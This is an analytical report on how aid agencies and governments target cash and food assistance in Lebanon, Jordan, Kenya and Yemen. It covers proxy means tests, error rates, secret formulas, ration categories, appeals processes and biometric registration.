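In mid-2018 about 976,000 Syrian refugees were registered with UNHCR in Lebanon, and aid agencies were giving them more than $380 million a year in cash and food. UNHCR paid about 33,000 families $175 a month for a year, and WFP ran a second cash programme for about 23,000 families. Many other refugees received only food assistance. From 2016 the two agencies used a regression to predict each family's spending, and they used a common score for these programmes.

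Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues (2020) describe and test the 2018 formula in *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data*, which the *Journal of Development Economics* published in 2021. Three of the seven researchers worked for UNHCR in Lebanon, so the agency was partly assessing its own method.

They used two sets of data. Interviewers had asked 4,364 refugee households in all 26 districts what they spent, during three weeks in April and May 2018. UNHCR's database held a registration record for every family known to it, including those in the survey. The researchers matched the two and fitted this equation:

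log(yᵢ) = p₀ + p₁xᵢ₁ + p₂xᵢ₂ + … + pₖxᵢₖ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is monthly spending per person in family i, each x is a fact from the family's record, each p is a weight, and eᵢ is the part of the logarithm of spending that these facts don't predict. Because the equation predicts the logarithm of spending, a weight works roughly as a percentage. For example, a weight of −0.10 on household size lowers predicted spending per person by about 10% for each extra household member.

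The candidate facts included family size, members' ages and schooling, disabilities and medical conditions, the sex of the head of household, year of arrival, district of residence, home province in Syria and previous jobs there. None described what the family owned or currently earned. The researchers withheld some fields as too sensitive to publish, such as specific medical conditions and children's daily activities. Refugees had a strong reason to give UNHCR this information however the agency used it, because registration gave them proof of identity that could protect them from arrest or forced return.

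To choose the weights, the researchers used lasso, a form of regression common in machine learning. Ordinary regression finds the weights that fit the survey most closely, so it can also fit chance patterns in the data. Lasso caps the sum of the weights' absolute values, Σ|pⱼ| ≤ λ, which pushes the weights of weak predictors to zero. To set the cap λ, the researchers split the survey into ten parts and tested the model on each part after fitting it to the other nine. They then took the simplest model whose error was close to the lowest. A person could still apply the resulting weights with a calculator.

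Staff applied the weights to every family in the database. A family with predicted spending below $87 per person a month counted as "severely vulnerable". The Lebanese government had set this amount as the cost of subsistence, which covered basic food, rent for a pitch in an informal camp, water, clothes, transport and communication. Families that scored as poor tended to be large, to be headed by a woman and to have few working-age men.

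Families already receiving cash spend more, so a formula that ignored this would score them as better off, and they would unfairly lose the cash. To prevent this, the researchers used the model to estimate the effect of current aid, then set the weights for that aid to zero when scoring families for the next year.

The agencies usually recalculated the scores in July and August, and the new list applied from November to the following October. A change entered in a family's record in September could therefore have no effect for 14 months. Many changes would never have had an effect, because the record did not include current earnings.

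### How one record can move a family across the line

The agencies did not publish the real weights, but a simplified formula with invented ones shows how the scoring works:

log(predicted spending) = 4.80 − 0.10 × (family size) + 0.60 × (share of members who are men aged 18 to 50) − 0.50 × (share of members with a disability)

A family of five might have two working-age parents, a 17-year-old son and two younger daughters. One member in five is a man aged 18 to 50, so the formula gives 4.80 − 0.50 + 0.12 = 4.42. The exponential of 4.42 is about 83, so predicted spending is $83 per person and the family qualifies. The table shows what happens when the family's record changes.

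| What the record contains | Log score | Predicted spending | Below $87? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son aged 17 | 4.42 | $83 | Yes |
| Son aged 18 | 4.54 | $94 | No |
| Son aged 18, and one daughter's disability now on record | 4.44 | $85 | Yes |

The family loses its eligibility when the son has his birthday, even if he is still at school or cannot find work. The third row shows why people need to see their own records. If the daughter has always had a disability and nobody wrote it down, the family has lost aid through a clerical omission. The family could easily correct this if it knew that the field exists and affects eligibility.

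### How well the formula found the poorest refugees

Altındağ and colleagues compared their formula with other ways of calculating the score, including one that would have required visiting every family to record its housing and belongings. All the error rates below use the $87 line.

| Method | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| Registration records, lasso | 26.7% | 30.9% |
| Registration records, ordinary regression | 25.9% | 36.4% |
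| Registration records, random forest | 23.1% | 39.1% |
| Household visits, lasso | 24.3% | 28.6% |

The formula therefore missed about 27 of every 100 families that spent less than $87 per person. It classified roughly 55% of refugees as below the line, and a lottery with that many places would have missed about 45 of every 100 such families. Visiting every family would have lowered both errors by about two percentage points. This difference is small but may well be real. The researchers dismiss it as statistically insignificant because the margins of error overlap, which is a weak test.

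UNHCR and WFP also tested the formula more rigorously than most studies of this kind do. In July 2018, after the formula was final, they sent interviewers to 521 families who had not been in the original survey. Two interviewers visited each family and recorded its spending without knowing its score. Both error rates were between 29% and 30%, slightly lower than the 31% to 32% the researchers had estimated for the same districts. The test shows that the formula worked on new families, but they came from only 11 of Lebanon's 26 districts. Only a few months had passed, so it doesn't show that the formula would keep working for years. The test was also meant to persuade sceptical field staff to accept a method that removed their face-to-face contact with refugees.

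About 110,000 families were below the $87 line for severe vulnerability, but the two main cash programmes had room for about 56,000. Even a perfect formula would have left about half of these families without the monthly cash, so the headline error rates do not show who missed out. The agencies needed to find the poorest of the severely vulnerable families, and Altındağ and colleagues show that error rates rise as a programme serves a smaller share of the population.

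The case for using existing records rests on cost. At $25 a visit, surveying some 200,000 households would cost about $5 million, enough to pay $175 a month to more than 2,300 extra families for a year. But the survey's greater accuracy would save about 2,500 families from wrongful exclusion, so the cost argument is weaker than it first appears. The calculation also places no value on the chance a visit gives a family to learn that it is being assessed and to correct its record.

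By 2021 the agencies had begun dividing the cash budget among the 26 districts according to each one's share of the country's poor refugees, before using a formula to choose the poorest families within each district. A family could therefore miss out on cash while a family with the same score in another district received it.

### Takaful, Jordan's cash programme for poor citizens

Takaful is a state programme for Jordanian citizens, paid for with World Bank loans. Humanitarian agencies do not choose its recipients, although WFP helped set up its payments, home visits and complaint system. Jordan's National Aid Fund launched it in May 2019, as the government was removing fuel subsidies and raising taxes under agreements with the International Monetary Fund. Takaful gives families 40 to 136 dinars a month ($56 to $192).

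The fullest outside account is Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect*, which describes the rules as of June 2023. Its researchers did 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023. Interviewees included 36 people who had applied for Takaful and nine who had applied for aid without saying which kind. The rest included shop workers who help people apply, business owners, charity staff and government employees. The researchers also read 395 posts and comments in two Facebook groups about the programme. *Automated Neglect* describes how people came to be refused, but it can't be used to estimate the refusal rate because the sample was not random.

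The Fund selects families in two stages. It first checks whether a household meets the basic conditions, such as having a Jordanian applicant and living below the official poverty line. It then uses 57 indicators of income and wealth to rank the households that pass, and enrols those ranked poorest until the places run out. Much of the data comes from a registry linked to 37 government agencies, which hold records of things like cars, businesses, jobs and pensions. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so at least 280,000 would have missed out under any formula.

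It is not clear whether the ranking uses machine learning. The government said the method sorts households into ten layers of a hundred sub-layers each. Human Rights Watch showed this description to researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who could not tell from it what kind of algorithm was used or whether staff had set the weights by hand. The Fund refused to disclose the full list of indicators or their weights, saying they were for internal use and "constantly changing".

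### Traits that counted against poor families

The Fund did explain some of the indicators to Human Rights Watch. It disqualifies any household that owns a car less than five years old or a business worth 3,000 dinars ($4,231) or more. An older car only lowers a household's chances. The Fund also assumes a fixed income from each animal a family owns and treats higher water and electricity use as a sign of wealth.

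Each of these makes some sense on average, but poor families can fail them for reasons other than wealth. In the village of Burbaita, people need cars to fetch water. "The car destroyed us," said Mariam, whose family lost its payments in 2022 and sometimes could not afford fuel. Families in badly insulated flats may use more electricity because they are poor. Nearly everyone Human Rights Watch asked about electricity used 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, well above the median of 300.

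Still, most of these people could only guess why the Fund had refused them. Because the weights were secret, neither they nor Human Rights Watch could confirm that the car or the electricity bill had led to the refusal. The Fund pointed out that about a quarter of recipients own cars.

A rule about living costs distorted the data more directly. The Fund requires an applicant's declared income to be at least about 80% of declared expenses, because many people had reported high expenses and no income. Abdelhameed, who worked in a coffee shop in Amman, earned 250 dinars a month and had costs of about 460. To meet the 80% rule, he would have had to declare an income of at least 368 dinars or reduce his declared expenses to about 310. He understated his expenses, and ten applicants in all said they had altered one of the two figures. Overstating income is riskier, because the Fund ranks a household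 by its declared income whenever that is higher than the formula's estimate. An applicant who lives on loans and help from relatives may therefore have to enter a false income to submit the form, and then be ranked by it.

A third problem comes from the law and would remain even if the formula predicted income perfectly. The Fund counts only Jordanians when it calculates household size, and Jordanian women generally cannot pass their citizenship to a foreign husband or their children. Hiba, who is married to a Syrian and has three children, therefore counts as a household of one. The programme paid her family during the pandemic under looser rules, then stopped. A woman in her position is less likely to qualify, and if she does, she receives the minimum of 40 dinars.

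People also adapted to what they believed the formula contained. One community activist in Burbaita registered six or seven of his neighbours' cars in his name so that the neighbours could apply. Keeping the formula secret had not prevented gaming, and it left honest applicants with less idea of what to correct.

### Appeals and official replies

Rejected households receive a message that they are "not among the poorest". They can appeal online, by phone or at an office. But in a 2020 survey of applicants by the Fund and UNICEF, 75% did not know that they could complain about registration and 67% did not know that the helpline existed. The Fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022. It had 107 employees working on Takaful, so even if all of them had handled appeals, each would have had about 934.

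The Fund told Human Rights Watch that its staff had responded to 98% of grievances, but those responses did not always explain the decision. When a widow whom Human Rights Watch calls Fatima appealed a refusal, the Fund upheld it without giving a reason. She suspected that her marriage to an Egyptian had counted against her but had no way to find out.

Applicants must also let the Fund look up their government records. The World Bank noted that they consent to this, but a family that refuses cannot complete an application. At the time, Jordan's parliament was still considering its first data protection law. Access Now, a digital rights group, feared that the state could use applicants' data against people who joined protests.

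The World Bank defended Takaful as one of the "most redistributive and cost-effective" programmes against poverty in Jordan, and said that information systems could not replace contact between institutions and people. It was working with the Fund to refine the formula and expected to publish an evaluation in July 2023. It acknowledged that recipients faced fees to withdraw their money. The Fund replied that, apart from the rules on newer cars and larger businesses, no single indicator excludes anyone. That is true of any weighted formula, but a family near the cutoff can still fail to qualify because it owns an old truck.

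Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to abandon the formula and pay benefits to everyone in certain groups, such as children, older people and people with disabilities. In the meantime, it wants the Fund to publish the formula's indicators, weights and error rates.

### Whether poverty formulas miss too many people

*Hit and Miss* (Kidd and Athias, 2020) makes a wider case against these formulas. It used national household surveys to examine 42 social protection schemes and registries in 25 countries. Of the 25 schemes and registries that covered less than a quarter of the people they were meant to choose from, 12 had exclusion errors above 70%, and five had errors above 90%. The best of them, Brazil's Bolsa Família, missed 44% of its intended recipients. The four universal schemes, which aim to reach everyone in a group such as older people, each missed less than 10%.

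The 44% minimum holds only for these narrow schemes, though Nowak applies it to all 42. South Africa's child grant, which uses a simple income test to leave out the better-off, missed 13%, and the country's old-age grant missed 8%.

The size of these errors depends partly on how Kidd and Athias define them. If a scheme reaches 14% of families, they take the poorest 14% as its intended recipients. A lottery would therefore have an exclusion error of 100% minus the scheme's coverage, which is high for small schemes. Bolsa Família covered 14% of families and reached 56% of its intended recipients, four times as many as a lottery would. But Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme did little better than a lottery, although it combined a formula with selection by communities.

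Their other measure, the share of the poorest fifth whom a scheme misses, can be even more misleading. One Uzbek allowance missed 98% of the poorest fifth, but it covered only 1% of households, so even perfect selection would have missed 95%. The universal schemes do well almost by definition, since an old-age pension that reaches 92% of older people must miss 8%. Kidd and Athias call the link between coverage and exclusion unsurprising and accept that universal schemes cost more.

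Defenders of targeting can also mislead with statistics. Kidd and Athias cite a World Bank finding that 70% of the recipients of an Indonesian programme were in the poorest 40% of the population. This figure makes the targeting look more accurate than it was, because the programme was aimed at the poorest 5%, and another study found that it missed 93% of them.

Two years earlier, Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, had argued that when the budget is fixed, targeting should be judged against how much good the same money would do if the government spread it more widely, not by exclusion error. In the invented village of 100 households, suppose an agency has $3,000 a month. It can give every household $30, so the 30 poorest receive $900 between them. Or it can give $100 to each of 30 households that a formula selects. If the formula finds 21 of the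 30 poorest, they receive $2,100, more than twice as much, but the other nine get nothing instead of $30 each.

To weigh such gains and losses, Hanna and Olken simulated programmes using surveys of 263,705 households in Indonesia and 46,305 in Peru. They fitted a proxy means test to half of each survey, applied it to the other half, and compared different cut-offs under the same budget. They scored the results with the formula that Aiken and colleagues later used for Togo, which gives an extra dollar far more weight when it goes to a poorer person. The highest-scoring programme in Indonesia paid about 19% of the population and missed 58.2% of the poor, while the one in Peru paid about 18% and missed 52.4%. By this measure, a small budget is best spent on large payments to few people, even though most poor households then get nothing.

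These simulations make targeting look better than it is in practice, because they assume that every household takes part, answers truthfully and has no change in circumstances before the next survey. Hanna and Olken acknowledge that real errors may be larger because incomes vary and surveys are infrequent. They still assess Indonesia's actual cash programme by finding the point on the simulated curve with the same rate of payments to better-off households. A programme that also misses poor households because of bad data or local favouritism would do less good than that point suggests.

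They also concede much of the critics' case on fairness. With a mid-range cut-off, households with similar incomes got different results about 20% of the time in Peru and 30% in Indonesia. Governments keep the formula's weights secret because people learn to exploit them, as in Colombia, where many households came to report scores just below the cut-off. As a result, villagers who are turned away can hardly check whether the official was right. Governments can still help by giving people information that doesn't reveal the formula. In an Indonesian experiment by Hanna, Olken and others, the government mailed identification cards directly to eligible households in some villages, and people there received 26% more subsidised rice than people elsewhere.

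The main disagreement is over whether the budget is really fixed. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank book, argues that when money is rationed, cutting payments to better-off households is one way to free up money for poor ones. Aid agencies fit this description fairly well, since UNHCR, for example, cannot raise taxes. Spreading the money for 56,000 families over all 200,000 refugee households in Lebanon would have cut each payment by nearly three-quarters, so the case for some kind of selection among refugees there is strong.

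Jordan can raise taxes and decide how to spend them, so the critics have a better case there. Development Pathways, the consultancy behind *Hit and Miss*, estimated that modest benefits for all children, older people and people with disabilities would cost 280 million dinars in the first year, or less than 1% of national income, rising to slightly above 2% by 2035. Payments to 120,000 households at Takaful's rates would cost between 58 and 196 million dinars a year. The universal package would cost at least 1.4 times as much, and a fair comparison has to include what else the government could do with the difference. In the package's favour, Hanna and Olken argue that voters may support a larger budget if more of them benefit.

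### What machine learning adds

In Lebanon, machine learning improved targeting modestly. Lasso had an inclusion error of 30.9%, compared with 36.4% for ordinary regression, but its exclusion error was slightly higher. The random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, identified more of the poor but also selected many more families who were not poor. An agency could get some of the same effect by raising the cut-off in a simpler formula.

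Adding better information helped about as much as changing the technique. When Altındağ and colleagues added survey questions to the registration data one at a time, the most useful question was about the type of housing, mainly whether a family lived in a flat or a tent. It reduced error by about two percentage points, enough to match a full household survey. Refugees can also understand this question and correct the answer.

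Gonzales Martinez and Cooray (2025), in *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning*, report a larger gain in Indonesia. They grouped neighbouring districts with similar spending levels, fitted a separate model to each group, and included information about nearby areas. Exclusion error fell from 28% with standard machine learning to 20%. Their target was the poorest 40%, who are much easier to identify than the poorest 10%. The method would also make a family's score depend partly on conditions in surrounding districts, which the family could not correct in an appeal.

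None of these techniques can supply facts missing from the data, such as a debt or a lost job, or change a rule that leaves foreign children out of the household count.

### Choosing whom to cut in Lebanon

Since 2024, Lebanon has also provided a test of different selection methods on real families. WFP began giving food to poor Lebanese households in 2020, after the economy collapsed, through a programme separate from the one for Syrian refugees. Funding cuts later forced it to choose which households to drop. *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis* (Baliki, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) examines a planned cut from 58,501 households to 25,160 in January 2024. WFP's own evaluation office carried out the study with an outside research centre, and the team finished its analysis in January 2026, a month before hostilities between Israel and Lebanon resumed.

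The evaluators randomly divided the households into four equal groups and applied a different selection method to each. One method was a proxy means test that predicted spending, and another gave points for belonging to certain categories. WFP kept helping the households that each method ranked as most vulnerable and stopped helping the others. The evaluators then compared the groups' food consumption, spending, mental wellbeing and how often people appealed. Some households received six months' warning instead of the usual one month, to test whether it helped them prepare.

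Sixty-one per cent of the households would have kept their food assistance under at least one of the four methods and lost it under at least one other. A random draw decided which method WFP used, so it could also decide whether these families kept their aid. A family could have lost its aid even if its record had no errors, so an appeal that only corrected the data would not have helped.

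## Kenya: ration categories and appeals in refugee camps

In August 2025, WFP, UNHCR and Kenya's Department of Refugee Services began giving households in Kakuma camp and the nearby Kalobeyei settlement different rations, under a system they call "differentiated assistance". Every registered refugee had previously received the same ration, so WFP was cutting the rations of people who had never had to show that they were poor, whereas it had earlier selected the households it dropped in Lebanon as poor. Kakuma and Kalobeyei, in the dry north-western county of Turkana, hold about 308,000 people, and South Sudanese are the largest group. The system also covers Dadaab, a larger group of camps in the east, and most official figures combine all three places.

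### From equal rations to four categories

The agencies had planned a slower change. According to WFP's *Kenya Country Brief January 2025* (2025), they would first tell the most vulnerable households their category and let others object. They would separate the two middle categories later in the year, once they knew more about how people earned a living. After funding collapsed, WFP suspended its cash transfers in June and cut food from 40% to 32% of the minimum food basket, the lowest level ever in its refugee operation in Kenya. The basket, which costs about $20 a month, is the food a person needs for basic nutrition.

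From August, a household's ration depended on its category. The shares below come from the World Bank's *Building Evidence to Enhance the Welfare of Refugees and Host Communities* (2026), and the rations from WFP's *Kenya Country Brief August 2025* (2025) and *Kenya Annual Country Report 2025*.

| Category | Share of refugees | Ration in August 2025 | Ration in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: highly vulnerable | 29% | 40% of the basket | 60% |
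| 2: limited ability to meet basic needs | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 3: partially self-reliant | 16% | None | 20% |
| 4: self-reliant | 4% | None | None |
| No category | 11% | None | No rate given |

The last row consists of people whom staff did not reach, some of whom had moved away.

Category 3 received nothing in August and about $4 a month per person from the end of September, when new donor money arrived. The households had not become poorer. The agencies were using one set of labels for both targeting and prioritisation. A family could appeal its classification as partially self-reliant, but not the decision to give that group no food.

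In August, WFP gave 40% of a basket to the 29% of people in Category 1 and 20% to the 40% in Category 2. Divided equally among everyone, that food would have come to 0.29 × 40 + 0.40 × 20, or about 20% of a basket each. Category 2 therefore received about what it would have under equal rations. Category 1 received twice as much, and the extra food came from the equal shares that the remaining 31% did not receive. In December, an equal share would have been about 37%, so Category 2 also gained slightly.

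Many refugees would have preferred equal shares. "Let everyone get the same, even if it's just a spoonful," a single mother called Amina told three Oxford researchers, Madison Bakewell, Vittorio Bruni and Olivier Sterck. Their article *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid*, first published in The New Humanitarian and republished by allAfrica, argues that an exclusion error leaves a family with nothing, while an inclusion error does little harm in Kakuma because nearly everyone is poor and families with a little more are expected to share it. The case for categories is that a fifth of a basket is not enough to live on, so a household with no other income needs more than an equal share.

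Which side is right depends on whether the agencies could tell these households apart. The share of people they cut off for being self-reliant is at least plausible, because Categories 3 and 4 together make up 20%, and WFP's monitoring found that 82% of refugee households depended entirely on aid, leaving 18% that did not. But these figures don't show whether the agencies cut off the right families.

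### How the agencies sorted households

The agencies combined criteria from community discussions with data from several registers. None of the agencies describes using machine learning. According to the World Bank, more than 6,000 refugees took part in discussions over 18 months about how to tell which households can meet their basic needs. Joljol Yahya, a researcher who has lived in Kakuma as a refugee for more than a decade, disputes that this amounted to participation. Yahya writes in *Rethinking Refugee Differentiated Assistance Model* (2025) that the agencies consulted refugees only after designing the framework. Both accounts may be accurate, since people can help choose the signs of poverty without having any say in whether there should be categories.

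The main source of data was a house-to-house survey in April 2025 for the Enhanced Single Registry, Kenya's national database for social programmes. The agencies added business records from the chamber of commerce and county licensing offices, employment data, lists of shopkeepers who accepted WFP's vouchers, and the arrival dates of people who had come within the past year. The agencies' accounts list these sources but give no weights or cut-offs, so it is unclear whether staff added up points or applied a series of yes-or-no rules.

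Even when no model was involved, a family in the wrong category needs to know which facts put it there, whether those facts are true and current, and who can change the result. A family may still hold a trading licence after its shop has closed, for example. According to the German aid organisation Welthungerhilfe, Dominic Longolol, a South Sudanese refugee, worked for the Kenya Red Cross until he lost his job to budget cuts, and his family now gets no food aid. An old employment record could explain this, but he has no formula to check it against. Such records go out of date quickly in the camps, where the share of refugees with work fell from 13% to 6% between the World Bank's surveys of 2022–23 and 2024.

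The survey had gaps. WFP's *Kenya Country Brief June 2025* (2025) counts 510,885 people registered in Kakuma and Dadaab, about 69% of the camps' population, but the agencies gave a category to 89%. If these figures are right, roughly 150,000 people received a category without being surveyed. They may be wrong, because an earlier WFP brief on ReliefWeb gives the number registered as 828,331, which is more than the camps' population.

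MacDonald's (2025) interviews with 18 refugee leaders in the camps in September and October, reported in *Examining the Link between Aid, Integration, and Support for Refugees*, suggest one reason for the gap. The leaders said many people in Category 3 had refused the first survey because they feared it would force them to become Kenyan citizens. At the time, the government was promoting the Shirika Plan, which would turn the camps into ordinary towns, and rumours about citizenship were common. People were free to refuse the survey, but it seems nobody had made clear to them that their answers would affect their food.

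### How refugees learned their category

WFP and UNHCR planned to tell households in July what their categories were and how to appeal. WFP used town halls, help desks, radio, posters, WhatsApp and text messages, but only half of the people it later surveyed in the camps felt adequately informed about its programmes. Respondents cited language barriers and low literacy. About 79% knew how to contact WFP. UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Kenya* (2026) reports that 100% of refugees had access to safe ways to give feedback, which can only mean that the channels existed.

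Many people thought their category was wrong. Louise, a single mother in Category 3, told the Oxford researchers that she had young children, no job and no one to support her. James Ayuen, a community leader in Kalobeyei, was also in Category 3 and called it "a mockery", according to Nation's *Facing tough choices, some refugees at Kakuma opt back home*. The Oxford team concluded from its interviews that misclassification was widespread. Interviews can show that serious errors happened, but not how common they were, and people who have lost their food have an incentive to call the decision a mistake. Some parents had considered suicide in the hope that the agencies would reclassify their children.

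In March, before the categories affected anyone's food, refugees protested against a general ration cut. Devex's *US aid cuts cause uproar over food shortages in Kenyan refugee camp* reported that police opened fire and injured four people. A larger protest followed on 28 July, days before the first distribution by category. A source in the Department of Refugee Services told the news agency AFP that one person was dead, two police officers were injured and protesters had burned a WFP food station, according to Citizen Digital's *One dead, two police officers injured as protests erupt at Kakuma* (2025). AFP had not then confirmed the death. The Oxford researchers later wrote that police had killed at least two people during protests against the new system.

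In its August brief, WFP wrote that the demonstration had turned violent and blamed funding cuts for the rising tension, but did not mention any deaths. In its annual report, WFP instead blamed misinformation, political interference and uncertainty about rations. False rumours did circulate, but losing their food was reason enough for people to object.

The protests had stopped by the autumn. The refugee leaders MacDonald interviewed attributed this mainly to armed police at food distributions. Many households in Categories 1 and 2 were sharing their small rations with neighbours who had no food. In October a person in Category 1 received about 173 grams of rice, 50 grams of lentils and 35 millilitres of oil a day, roughly 1,100 kilocalories. Other refugees left for South Sudan, often after selling the iron sheets from their roofs to pay for the journey.

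### One appeal from start to finish

Suppose a widow in Kakuma with three children learns in July that she is in Category 3. The county's records still list her late husband's trading licence. This example is hypothetical, but the steps below follow the agencies' descriptions of the process.

A refugee who disputes her ration category can go to one of WFP's eight help desks in the camps, call a free hotline, or send a text or email. She can also use a UNHCR self-service kiosk to book an appointment about a complaint or a correction to her data. Her case then goes to a joint "recourse mechanism" that the Department of Refugee Services, UNHCR and WFP set up for complaints about categories.

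Under the general guidance that WFP and UNHCR give their country offices, staff should next clean and sort the appeals data and refer each case to registration staff or a caseworker, who visits the household if necessary. Someone should then give the person who appealed an answer. The agencies warn that appeals usually peak in the first weeks and that offices may need extra staff for about three months. In Kenya, they trained 102 people from the refugee department and partner organisations for this work. But their accounts of the Kenyan mechanism do not specify who makes the final decision, what evidence is enough or how long a decision may take.

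The evidence the widow needs would depend on the kind of mistake she reports. A related checklist from WFP and UNHCR separates households that miss out because their data are outdated, inaccurate or missing from vulnerable households that do not meet the criteria. The widow belongs to the first group, and a death certificate or a visit to the closed shop might settle her case. If the licence were real but the shop earned almost nothing, she would belong to the second group and have to prove that she lacks an adequate income, which is much harder to document. In either case, she has to guess that the licence is the problem unless someone tells her.

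WFP last gave her and her children food in June, in a double distribution meant to cover June and July at 32% of the basket. In August, households in Categories 1 and 2 collected two months of food and she got none. If staff reclassified her quickly, she could join an extra distribution that WFP planned for September. If not, her first help would be the Category 3 cash at the end of that month, about $16 for a family of four. So even a successful appeal would probably have left her without rations for a month or more.

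Under WFP and UNHCR's checklist, offices should open appeals before they start distributing aid by the new criteria. Kenya's timetable may have met that rule by a few weeks, but opening appeals early does little good if households lose their food before their appeals are decided. The agencies could have kept households that appealed on a small ration until they received a decision. WFP received just over 12,000 complaints after the categorisation. If each came from a separate household of five, a 20% ration for all these households would have cost about $240,000 a month. WFP's funding gap for its Kenya operation was then about $5.8 million a month. But everyone who had lost food would have had a reason to appeal, and giving all of them this ration would have cost nearly four times as much.

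Filing an appeal could also be hard. Yahya, whom the categorisation affected directly, writes that complaint channels exist in Kakuma but are not structured, accessible or timely in practice. He struggled to file a complaint because he had no income, though he does not explain what he needed to pay for. The hotline is free, but a person still needs a charged phone to call it or a way to reach a desk. People with disabilities submitted less than 1% of the cases that WFP's feedback system in Kenya handled in 2025, although disability is one of the reasons for placing a household in Category 1.

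### What appeal statistics measure

WFP reports the 12,000 complaints but not how many led to a new category, though the extra distribution planned for September shows that some did. WFP also reports closing 99% of the 19,654 cases in its general feedback system that year, but staff can close a case either by correcting a mistake or by telling the person that nothing will change.

A published reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, would still not be an error rate. Let W be the number of households placed too low and R the number placed correctly. A share a of the first group appeals, and a share b of the second. Reviewers correct a share s of the real errors brought to them and mistakenly overturn a share f of the correct decisions. Then:

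reversal rate = (W·a·s + R·b·f) / (W·a + R·b)

error rate = W / (W + R)

The reversal rate depends on who appeals and how carefully staff review their cases. In the invented example below, an agency refuses food to 1,000 households and is wrong about 300 of them, so the error rate among refusals is always 30%. The example assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision.

| Appeals process | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate | Wrongly refused households still without food |
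|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to use, careful review | 800 | 240 | 30% | 60 |
| Hard to use, careful review | 40 | 30 | 75% | 270 |
| Easy to use, staff only recheck the database | 800 | 24 | 3% | 276 |

In the first row, the two rates match because both groups appeal equally often and reviewers make no mistakes. In the second, only people with very strong cases appeal, so most of them win. The third row has the lowest reversal rate, 3%, but the worst result, because staff compare each complaint with the same faulty record that caused it. A low reversal rate is therefore not proof that an agency's decisions are accurate.

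The same caution applies to the 12,000 complaints in Kenya. They equal about 12% of the 102,177 households in WFP's June count, but some households may have complained more than once, and others may not have known they could. Appeals also reveal almost nothing about inclusion errors, since households have little reason to complain about a ration that is too large.

Appeal records can still show the minimum number of wrong decisions. If the reviews are sound, this is the number of reversals, excluding those made because a household's situation changed after the categorisation. The reasons for reversals can also show which data led to the errors. For example, if half of the successful appeals in Kakuma involved old trading licences, staff could recheck every household with a licence, including those that had not appealed.

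To measure the error rate, the agencies would have to visit a random sample of households from every category, including households that had not complained. A sample of 1,000 refused households would be enough to measure a 30% error rate to within about three percentage points. In October 2025 WFP began a new survey in response to complaints about misclassification, especially in Category 3, and the refugee leaders told MacDonald that more people were taking part. This survey could correct many individual errors, but it would measure the error rate only if the agencies compared the old and new categories and accounted for the people who still refused to take part.

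### The categories in 2026

The agencies have kept the system and intend to expand it. In February 2026 the World Bank described the same four categories, with rations of 60%, 40%, 20% and nothing. A household can change category through an appeal, through the agencies' monitoring, or after a reassessment once it has been in Kenya for more than a year. The framework also provides for restoring aid to a self-reliant family that suffers a shock, which matters because jobs there disappear quickly. UNHCR also reports targeted cash payments to about 78,000 vulnerable people in Kakuma.

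Food aid now reaches about 642,500 people, down from 720,000 before the categories were introduced. The register has also shrunk. According to UNHCR, the Department of Refugee Services closed about 38,000 individual records in December 2025. WFP reports that 28,000 inaccurate records were removed that year, including duplicates and records with incomplete biometrics. Removing duplicates saves food for others, but an incomplete fingerprint record may belong to a real person, and if staff delete it, she has to get back on the register before she can dispute her category.

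The agencies also plan to use the categories for health insurance, water, education and livelihood support. They are building a central database of people eligible for livelihood support, and a platform called "Single Source of Truth" that links refugees' aid records to government systems. Shared records could spare families from reporting the same change to several offices, but a mistake in one record could also affect several kinds of aid. The widow with the outdated licence, for example, might lose help with her health insurance as well as her food.

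## Yemen: the dispute over biometric registration for food aid

The World Food Programme (WFP) and the Houthis, the armed movement that governs most of northern Yemen, argued for years over who should register food aid recipients and who should keep the records. During the dispute, WFP twice stopped its main food distributions, for 850,000 people in 2019 and for 9.5 million from December 2023.

The Houthis seized the capital, Sana'a, in 2014. The internationally recognised government, which Saudi Arabia supports, holds the south and east. Almost three-quarters of the Yemenis who lack enough food live in areas the Houthis control, according to an internal WFP audit (2025), so WFP could not reach most hungry people without Houthi consent.

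The disputed biometric registration system was not used to judge who was poor. WFP assessed poverty using other criteria and, in its later registrations, statistical modelling.

### Diverted food and the demand for biometrics

In December 2018, WFP discovered that a local partner with ties to the Houthi authorities was systematically diverting donated food, as El Yaakoubi and Barrington reported in *Yemen's Houthis and WFP dispute aid control as millions starve* (Reuters, June 2019). WFP was feeding more than 10 million Yemenis a month, mostly through partner organisations whose work it could rarely observe. A dishonest partner could add invented names to a recipient list, or claim to have fed people who had received nothing, and keep the food.

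WFP had been negotiating over biometrics since December 2017, and after this discovery it pressed harder. It wanted to enrol every recipient in SCOPE to find duplicates and check who collected the food. WFP was already enrolling people this way in government-held areas.

In early April 2019, Houthi leaders asked WFP to stop registering people in the north. Sources close to the talks told Reuters that the leaders had realised the system would bypass supervision by Sana'a. WFP's spokesman, Herve Verhoosel, said that some Houthi leaders were preventing WFP from checking independently whether food reached people on the brink of famine.

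### The Houthi objections

Mohammed Ali al-Houthi, who headed the Houthis' Supreme Revolutionary Committee, told Reuters that WFP was breaking Yemeni law by insisting on control of the data. The Houthis wanted the Social Welfare Fund, an agency in Sana'a, to run the registration. Al-Houthi said they had also offered to issue cards only to recipients, or to replace food with cash, and that WFP had refused. He called for an independent investigation because WFP took money from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which led the coalition fighting the Houthis. WFP replied that its donors did not affect its independence.

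The recognised government, like the Houthis, objected to outside control of biometric data. In December 2021 it told its local authorities not to let any organisation carry out biometric registration, according to an earlier internal audit by WFP (2022). WFP had to stop enrolling people in the south as well, with 1.1 million still to register.

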